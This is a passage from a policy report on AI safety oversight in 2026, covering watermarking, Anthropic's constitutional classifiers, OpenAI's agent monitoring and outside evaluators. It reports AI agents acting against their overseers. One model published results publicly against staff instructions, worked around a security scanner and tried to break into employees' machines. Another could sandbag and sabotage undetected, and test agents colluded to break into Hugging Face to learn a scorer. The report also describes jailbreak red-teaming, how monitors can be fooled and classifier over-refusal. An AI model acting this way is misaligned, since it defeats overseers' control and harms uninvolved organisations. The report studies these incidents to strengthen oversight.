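Another concern is that one company's method could become the norm. Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text, and OpenAI began working with Google in May 2026 to put SynthID marks in its images, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Google released the text method openly and each company uses its own key, so Google has little direct control over it. The code allows any technique that meets the requirements, but a company that must justify its choice to a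 regulator will naturally prefer a method with a published trial on 20 million responses. A weakness in that method could then affect several companies at once.

Two companies can use the same watermarking method and still be unable to detect each other's marks, because their keys differ. The code therefore offers several ways to connect detectors, including a shared service and a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Until one of these works, anyone checking a text may have to try each company's detector.

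Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are difficult to enforce on open models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer. The code encourages developers to build watermarks into their models, but this doesn't guarantee that every copy in use will apply them.

Classifiers, which look for signs of machine writing and don't need a key, could cover some of the gap. But Dathathri and colleagues describe their performance as inconsistent and note that they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. The code makes such tools optional because the drafters didn't consider them mature enough. For now, a text with no detectable mark could come from a person, an open model, a company with a different key, or a marked model whose text was too short for the mark to be detected.

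The code lets companies run panel studies on how well people understand detection results, but it doesn't require them. A useful study would show people the message "no watermark found" and ask whether they think a person wrote the text.

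## Safety classifiers and agent monitoring at frontier laboratories

AI companies also run tools that, unlike watermarks, can stop a model partway through its work. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block answers that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI uses monitors that follow what its AI agents do and, where possible, read the reasoning they write down. Both companies built these tools under their own safety policies and tried them on real traffic or work. Anthropic published enough to compare the cost of several versions. OpenAI's accounts from July to November 2026 mainly describe where its monitors run and how fast staff should respond. In September, OpenAI reported that its newest model had become harder to monitor.

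### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic builds its safety classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical weapons examples in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers for each category, and software then translates and rewords them for variety. The researchers train two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off at any point.

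Anthropic can respond to a new danger by rewriting the list of permitted and forbidden content and generating new examples. The list needs to include permitted content because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples would probably block many harmless chemistry questions.

Anthropic's first prototype classifier was far too strict, refusing about 44% of traffic on the company's chatbot site, Claude.ai. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed answers to forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. One apparent success was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

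The team then built a lighter version and ran it on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

The 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers and the 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different classifiers, so quoting them together would be misleading. The prototype withstood the human attacks but refused nearly half of all requests. The lighter version was practical to run, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

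### A cheap check before an expensive one

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described how Anthropic had made the classifiers much cheaper. A weak classifier reads every exchange, and a stronger one reads only those that the weak one finds suspicious. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks, and e is the share of exchanges that go on to the second. In the first such system, the weak classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of using the strong classifier on everything, and the weak classifier accounted for 77% of that total.

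The researchers then replaced the weak classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the internal activity the guarded model produces anyway. They estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. The first check therefore added almost no computation. With 5.5% of exchanges going to the second check, the total fell to about 0.055 of the computation needed to run the second check on every exchange, an eighth of the previous figure.

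The first check can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some extra compute. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second check, which averages the scores from the probe and the strong classifier. These two tend to make different mistakes. The system would refuse about 500 exchanges.

| System | Queries refused in live traffic | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
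|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 0.073% | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both together | 0.038% | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Weak classifier, then strong one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

### A month in shadow mode

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and its refusal rate was 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues present this as a large improvement on the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design in the table's first row refused only 0.073%, so the final system's rate was about a third lower than that design's. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

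The saving in compute is much clearer. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add about 0.8%. That is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running AI models.

The live figures also show a difference between the first two systems in the table that the stored data could not. The researchers had set both to refuse 0.1% of queries in WildChat, a collection of past chatbot conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic one refused queries about twice as often as the other (0.073% versus 0.038%).

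The 0.05% refusal rate includes every query the system would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so the share of correct refusals depends on how many queries were dangerous. If 100 queries in a million were dangerous and the system caught 90, 18% of its 500 refusals would be correct. If only ten were dangerous and it caught nine, the share would be under 2%. A low share matters less here than it does for a monitor whose flags people must review, because a wrong refusal takes up no staff time.

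A wrong refusal leaves the user without an answer, and wrong refusals are unlikely to fall evenly. Sharma and colleagues found the extra refusals more noticeable for chemistry questions, and the probe in the later system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose half of the 500 refusals per million queries fell on the 1% of queries that concern chemistry or biology. Those queries would then be refused 2.5% of the time, 50 times the average rate. Publishing a separate refusal rate for science questions would show how serious the problem is.

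Shadow mode could not measure the miss rate, so Anthropic paid attackers to look for weaknesses, which serves the same purpose as planting cases. The last system did best, with one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. At the first system's rate, attackers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, and Anthropic changed the payments and target questions between rounds.

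The paid attackers may have been less skilled than the people the classifier most needs to stop. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When each step looks harmless

A classifier of this kind judges one exchange at a time. An AI agent may take thousands of small actions over hours or days, and its owner needs to know where they are leading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company learned this from a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods.

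Only OpenAI staff were using the model, under company monitoring, but it behaved in ways that tests before release had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published its results on a public website after staff told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another it worked around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

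OpenAI paused internal use and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

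The replay was a sensible first check, but it gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. OpenAI had also used the same failures to design its safeguards, so the test couldn't show how well the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. A small set can't establish a low miss rate, even if the monitor catches every serious case in it. The lack of serious incidents afterwards is encouraging, but OpenAI relied partly on the monitor to find such incidents.

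OpenAI itself judged the missed cases to be minor. In one, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to other employees, for no good reason. Another company might have classed that as serious. If two companies grade severity differently, their miss rates will not be comparable.

OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The user who decides whether an alert is false is also waiting for the work to finish, which gives them a reason to dismiss it. After a few false alarms, users may start to continue without considering the alert, as clinicians in the AI Airlock might accept an AI's reading of an X-ray.

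### From one model to all work with tools

In July OpenAI was still not monitoring all training and use of models with tools. It had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. It expanded the monitoring after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident the next section covers.

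OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the company's new monitoring system, which resembles Anthropic's cascade. Detectors that read the model's internal activity run on every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

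OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unresolved process is "immediately halted", which sounds more automatic than OpenAI's own wording.

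If both periods ran in full, an agent could continue for an hour after the system flagged its activity. That hour doesn't include any time before detection. These targets are reasonable for a process that ends with a human decision, but OpenAI's post doesn't report how often staff met them.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, though the share varies widely. Anthropic's classifiers need only about 1%. The difference makes sense because an agent's session can be very long and the investigators have to judge its purpose. A legal duty to monitor would be much harder for a small developer to meet at 20% than at 1%.

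OpenAI's coverage has grown quickly:

| Date | What OpenAI was monitoring |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The reasoning of its GPT-5 model in public use |
| By July 2026 | Whole sessions of the long-running model, in limited internal use |
| August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable models, and all use of its new model, Astra, with tools |
| September 2026 | All outside customers' use of Astra with tools |
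| November 2026 | Most internal and external use of its leading models, including all internal use with tools |

The first row comes from AEI (2025), an American think tank that called it the first such disclosure by any leading developer. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and measures coverage rather than detection, since a monitor can read every session and still miss much of what goes wrong.

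Wide coverage also increases the number of alerts. If a month of training includes a million agent sessions, a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts, or 33 a day. If each needed an investigation within half an hour, staff would have little time for anything else. The later stages of the monitor therefore have to remove almost all the false alerts without discarding the few real cases.

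### Reasoning that became harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. For example, an agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or hiding evidence, and its reasoning may show which.

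*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), endorsed by experts at several companies and universities, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that the method might be fragile. It urged developers to consider how their decisions in building a model would affect this kind of monitoring. At one point, OpenAI published some reassuring evidence in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't easily shape its written reasoning would have trouble hiding things from a monitor that reads it.

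That evidence no longer holds for OpenAI's newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its reasoning, according to Forkast, a news site. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers asked it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI's fuller account of the tests called the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

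OpenAI points out that in most of these tests people told the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of Astra hiding coded messages in ordinary text. These qualifications are fair, and the company deserves credit for publishing unfavourable results with a product launch. But a monitor matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly badly, and on OpenAI's own evidence the monitors have become less reliable in that case.

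The decline also makes one of the launch's better results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 sessions and the monitor detects 80, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitor detects 40. The flags would halve, although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. Separate OpenAI tests show that Astra stays within its limits better, so some of the improvement is probably real. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to know how many planted cases of misbehaviour the same monitor detects in each model.

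Part of the concern is that Astra uses looped processing, which passes the model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and can move some of the work out of the written reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring reasoning. Such a standard would have to limit how companies build models, which is a much larger demand than requiring them to run a monitor.

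### What outsiders can check

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose what to measure, ran the measurement and decided what to publish. Outsiders can still learn from the results, for example by comparing 0.38% with 0.073%, because Cunningham and colleagues published both figures. But outsiders cannot recount Anthropic's refusals, because those came from private conversations.

OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability tests and added results for older models to its published records. Other developers could run the same tests on their own models, which would give regulators comparable results. However, some of the tests rely on private data, and the released ones can become less useful if developers train on them.

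Outsiders can also review a company's evidence without running any tests. OpenAI found that, in some of its training, the AI models that assigned rewards had been able to read the trained model's reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it does. OpenAI studied the effects and concluded that its evidence did not show damage to monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Redwood discussed the work with OpenAI staff and offered to review other companies' documents in the same way.

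This review is more useful than a press release, but it started with evidence OpenAI chose to share. Reviewers can't easily discover that a more revealing test was left out, even if they can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from a table. The simplest improvement would be for an outside reviewer to prepare perhaps 100 agent sessions that break a rule, mix them into ordinary work without telling the monitoring staff, and record how many raise an alert and how long people take to respond. The company would need to protect its systems during the test, but the reviewer would not have to see customers' data.

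### What current laws ask for

Neither company began monitoring in response to a legal requirement, but developers now have to explain their practices to regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that sets out how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, 2026). Both are separate from the EU duties on high-risk systems that Spain's sandbox tested.

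Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's process for assessing and reducing the most serious risks covers models it has released. The process covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The pause that OpenAI reported in July followed such a case, in which a model got around restrictions while only company staff were using it. OpenAI also says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. If its monitoring of all internal work with tools is one of them, the company could scale it back without breaking either law.

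In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI made its most specific proposal later that month. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

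OpenAI's version applies the idea earlier, during training. This makes sense after the summer's incidents, because an agent with tools can cause harm before its developer has decided to release it. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" but concedes that it can't yet match the rigour of a safety case for an aircraft or a reactor, because AI systems behave in new ways at each level of capability.

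*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more details. The case would cover how the developer trained the model to behave, isolated it and monitored it. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The company would keep records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, give auditors enough access to check the case, and publish the findings of investigations into serious misbehaviour.

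The proposal would make the August alert rule firmer by pausing training automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long. This removes the risk that a tired or reluctant team lets the deadline pass, but it also makes every false alarm more disruptive. OpenAI wants its monitors to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, which usually means accepting more false alarms. A company that loses a day of training to each one will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. The safety case would therefore need to include the monitor's measured miss and false positive rates, and require a new review whenever either changes.

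The reviewers would all be senior people at the company whose training run is at stake. The dissenting report offers some protection, as does OpenAI's plan to make leaders' performance reviews depend partly on safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought it far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage.

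OpenAI now wants other companies to accept a similar test. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on which monitoring improvements they need before passing each level of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the first such threshold depend mainly on whether developers can monitor their models. The company acknowledges that it has an interest in common rules, because its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

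If a threshold depended on monitorability, developers would have a reason to raise the score by whatever means were easiest. One easy way would be to reward a model, deliberately or by accident, for writing reasoning that monitors rate as clear and harmless. The score would then rise while the reasoning became a worse guide to the model's behaviour. Before any company relies on such a test, someone would have to check it against models known to misbehave, including some trained to hide it.

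## Outside evaluators at frontier laboratories and the first audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which outsiders may check their safety work, and they largely set the terms. The terms have improved since 2023, when outside testers could not examine the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched. By December 2026 one evaluator had desks inside Anthropic, and others were starting work inside OpenAI. But that year AI agents under test also broke into organisations unconnected to the tests, so evaluations now need their own safeguards. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which leaves about a year to find out what an audit can show.

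### From an early version to the final one

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested the model for dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that ARC said it would have to test the final version, and fine-tune the model itself, before it could judge the launched model reliably. Fine-tuning matters because a model may refuse a task it is able to do, and a little extra training can stop it from refusing. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, a nonprofit. METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots.

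Governments then set up their own testing bodies. OpenAI made voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. From May 2025, AISI ran weekly tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to tools that OpenAI does not release, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Weekly access is more useful than a single test before launch because the tester can report a weakness and then try to break the fix. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys companies' safety practices, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

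Even so, the problem ARC had raised recurred in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration.

When METR tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was much more than ARC had received. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its published post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Readers could therefore take the company's influence into account, but could not see what it had changed, if anything.

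Voluntary access also affects what an evaluator is willing to write. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and argues that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave silently at any time, and that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. Regulatory sandboxes attract well-prepared volunteers, and this arrangement would also let a badly prepared company withdraw unnoticed partway through.

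### One evaluation, from request to published finding

Anthropic writes risk reports that explain why it considers the risks from its models acceptable, and METR has reviewed parts of several. For its first review, published in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of it, and interviewed key employees.

Anthropic's February 2026 report covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safeguards can't keep pace. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

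Anthropic also invited METR to study the question directly. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said the process had started earlier in the year. The company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of progress. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took roughly two and a half full-time METR employees, who interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

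The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

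METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews, so METR's own objections to the February survey apply to it too. It is also hard to reconcile with a rate of progress that had only doubled, although research depends on computing power as well as people's time.

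According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold training methods from rivals but not from a regulator, and no regulator had a role in this case.

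METR's access revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

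Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering at the time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It still allowed an inconvenient finding to be published, which is better evidence of METR's independence than any contractual promise.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". Over the following weeks, both companies sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

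Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work on these terms. Anthropic created three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't choose them or redact what they tell the regulator.

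OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The published terms vary widely:

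| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can redact material in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
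| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions. Statements by employees need its formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Two of the terms help compensate for this. Transluce will list every access request that OpenAI declined, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly treats an evaluator's right to explain its own limits as essential.

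Critics think the limits are too tight. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approved of the four assessors chosen but objected that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A legally required audit would probably start with that question.

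Informal conversations with employees matter because outside evaluators often don't know which documents to ask for. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, the dispute may well make other employees more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

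Some evaluators also have a commercial interest in the company they assess. Anthropic will pay its first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should do this job. METR, which has raised commitments of about $71 million from donors, can do without payment from laboratories more easily than a small newcomer can.

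By early December the embedded programmes had produced little for the public to judge. Transluce's six-week programme would run into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month programme into March at the earliest. McCandlish said METR's November findings on Anthropic came from work separate from the embedding promise. The best evidence for letting evaluators in comes from two shorter visits. METR staff spent three weeks at each company attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents, joined at OpenAI by a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities both times.

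### Tests that escaped onto other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

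The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI, which was running the test, did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were overconfident. The investigation's figures are probably a good guide to the scale of the attack but a weaker guide to its causes.

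On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The test environments should have been sealed from the internet but were not. A few days later OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also found its models acting outside the intended boundaries.

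AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test runs. If each action happened in a separate run, about one run in six included one, and the true rate for similar tests could be from about 10% to 23%. At any of those rates, a laboratory that runs thousands of tests should expect such actions unless it blocks them by technical means.

The failures had a common background. Testers often lower a model's safeguards deliberately to measure what it can do, not what it normally agrees to do, so the boundary around the test has to provide all the protection. In several cases that boundary depended on someone setting it up correctly, and the models had become capable enough to exploit a mistake. Monitoring was also too slow or too narrow to catch the problem as it happened.

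Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its models and resumed them with more secure test environments, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for the testing companies, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI extended its agent monitoring. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

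None of these tests was meant to be live. The organisations the agents attacked became participants without agreeing to it, which the EU's rules on real-world testing would not allow. Anyone planning a trial of a capable agent should therefore assume it may become live. The tester needs to check the isolation by trying to break it before the agent does, monitor the run, and give a named person the authority to stop it. Logs should be detailed enough to link outside activity to a particular test within hours. The developer and the evaluator should agree who will warn victims and who will pay for damage.

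Evaluators' security also matters, because attackers would like to have their access. In August, METR disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believed no sensitive information had leaked, but a thief could do much more with an embedded evaluator's credentials.

### What the new laws add to voluntary practice

Legislators are now making parts of this practice compulsory, while the White House has kept to promises:

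| Measure | What companies already did | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators | The same promise from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Many developers published safety policies | A legal duty to publish them and to report serious incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Some developers invited outsiders to review their risk reports | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
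| California SB 813 | Each developer picked its own evaluators | A registry of auditors |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Evaluators tested models on agreed terms | Powers for the European Commission to demand documents and access, appoint experts and impose fines |

The accord is the closest to existing practice. The companies pledged to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nothing happens to a company that breaks the pledge, and the wording could cover either METR's access at Anthropic or a consultant's short visit. OpenAI has presented its four pilots as support for the accord, although Altman's earlier promise went further.

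The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes publishing a safety policy a legal duty. METR described the basic parts of such a policy in 2023, and by February 2025 eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published one. New York's legislators could therefore see what these policies contained. The duty to report incidents changes more, because a developer might otherwise leave the victim to announce a break-in. But the act relies mainly on disclosure, which does not ensure that a policy is strong.

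Illinois goes further by removing the developer's choice about whether to be audited. An annual cycle could help, as METR's work on Anthropic suggests. METR criticised the February risk report in May and was able to examine the same subject again in the autumn with better data. Staffing looks manageable, since METR used about 28 person-weeks to answer one question at one company. Four questions of that size at each of the six companies in the accord would take about 15 people a year. It would be harder to find 15 people who understand the subject and have no business with any of the six companies.

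California's registry could deal with that second problem if its entry rules bar conflicts of interest. A registry that checks only qualifications would admit Accenture as readily as METR. It also wouldn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator on the list, unless someone else makes the choice.

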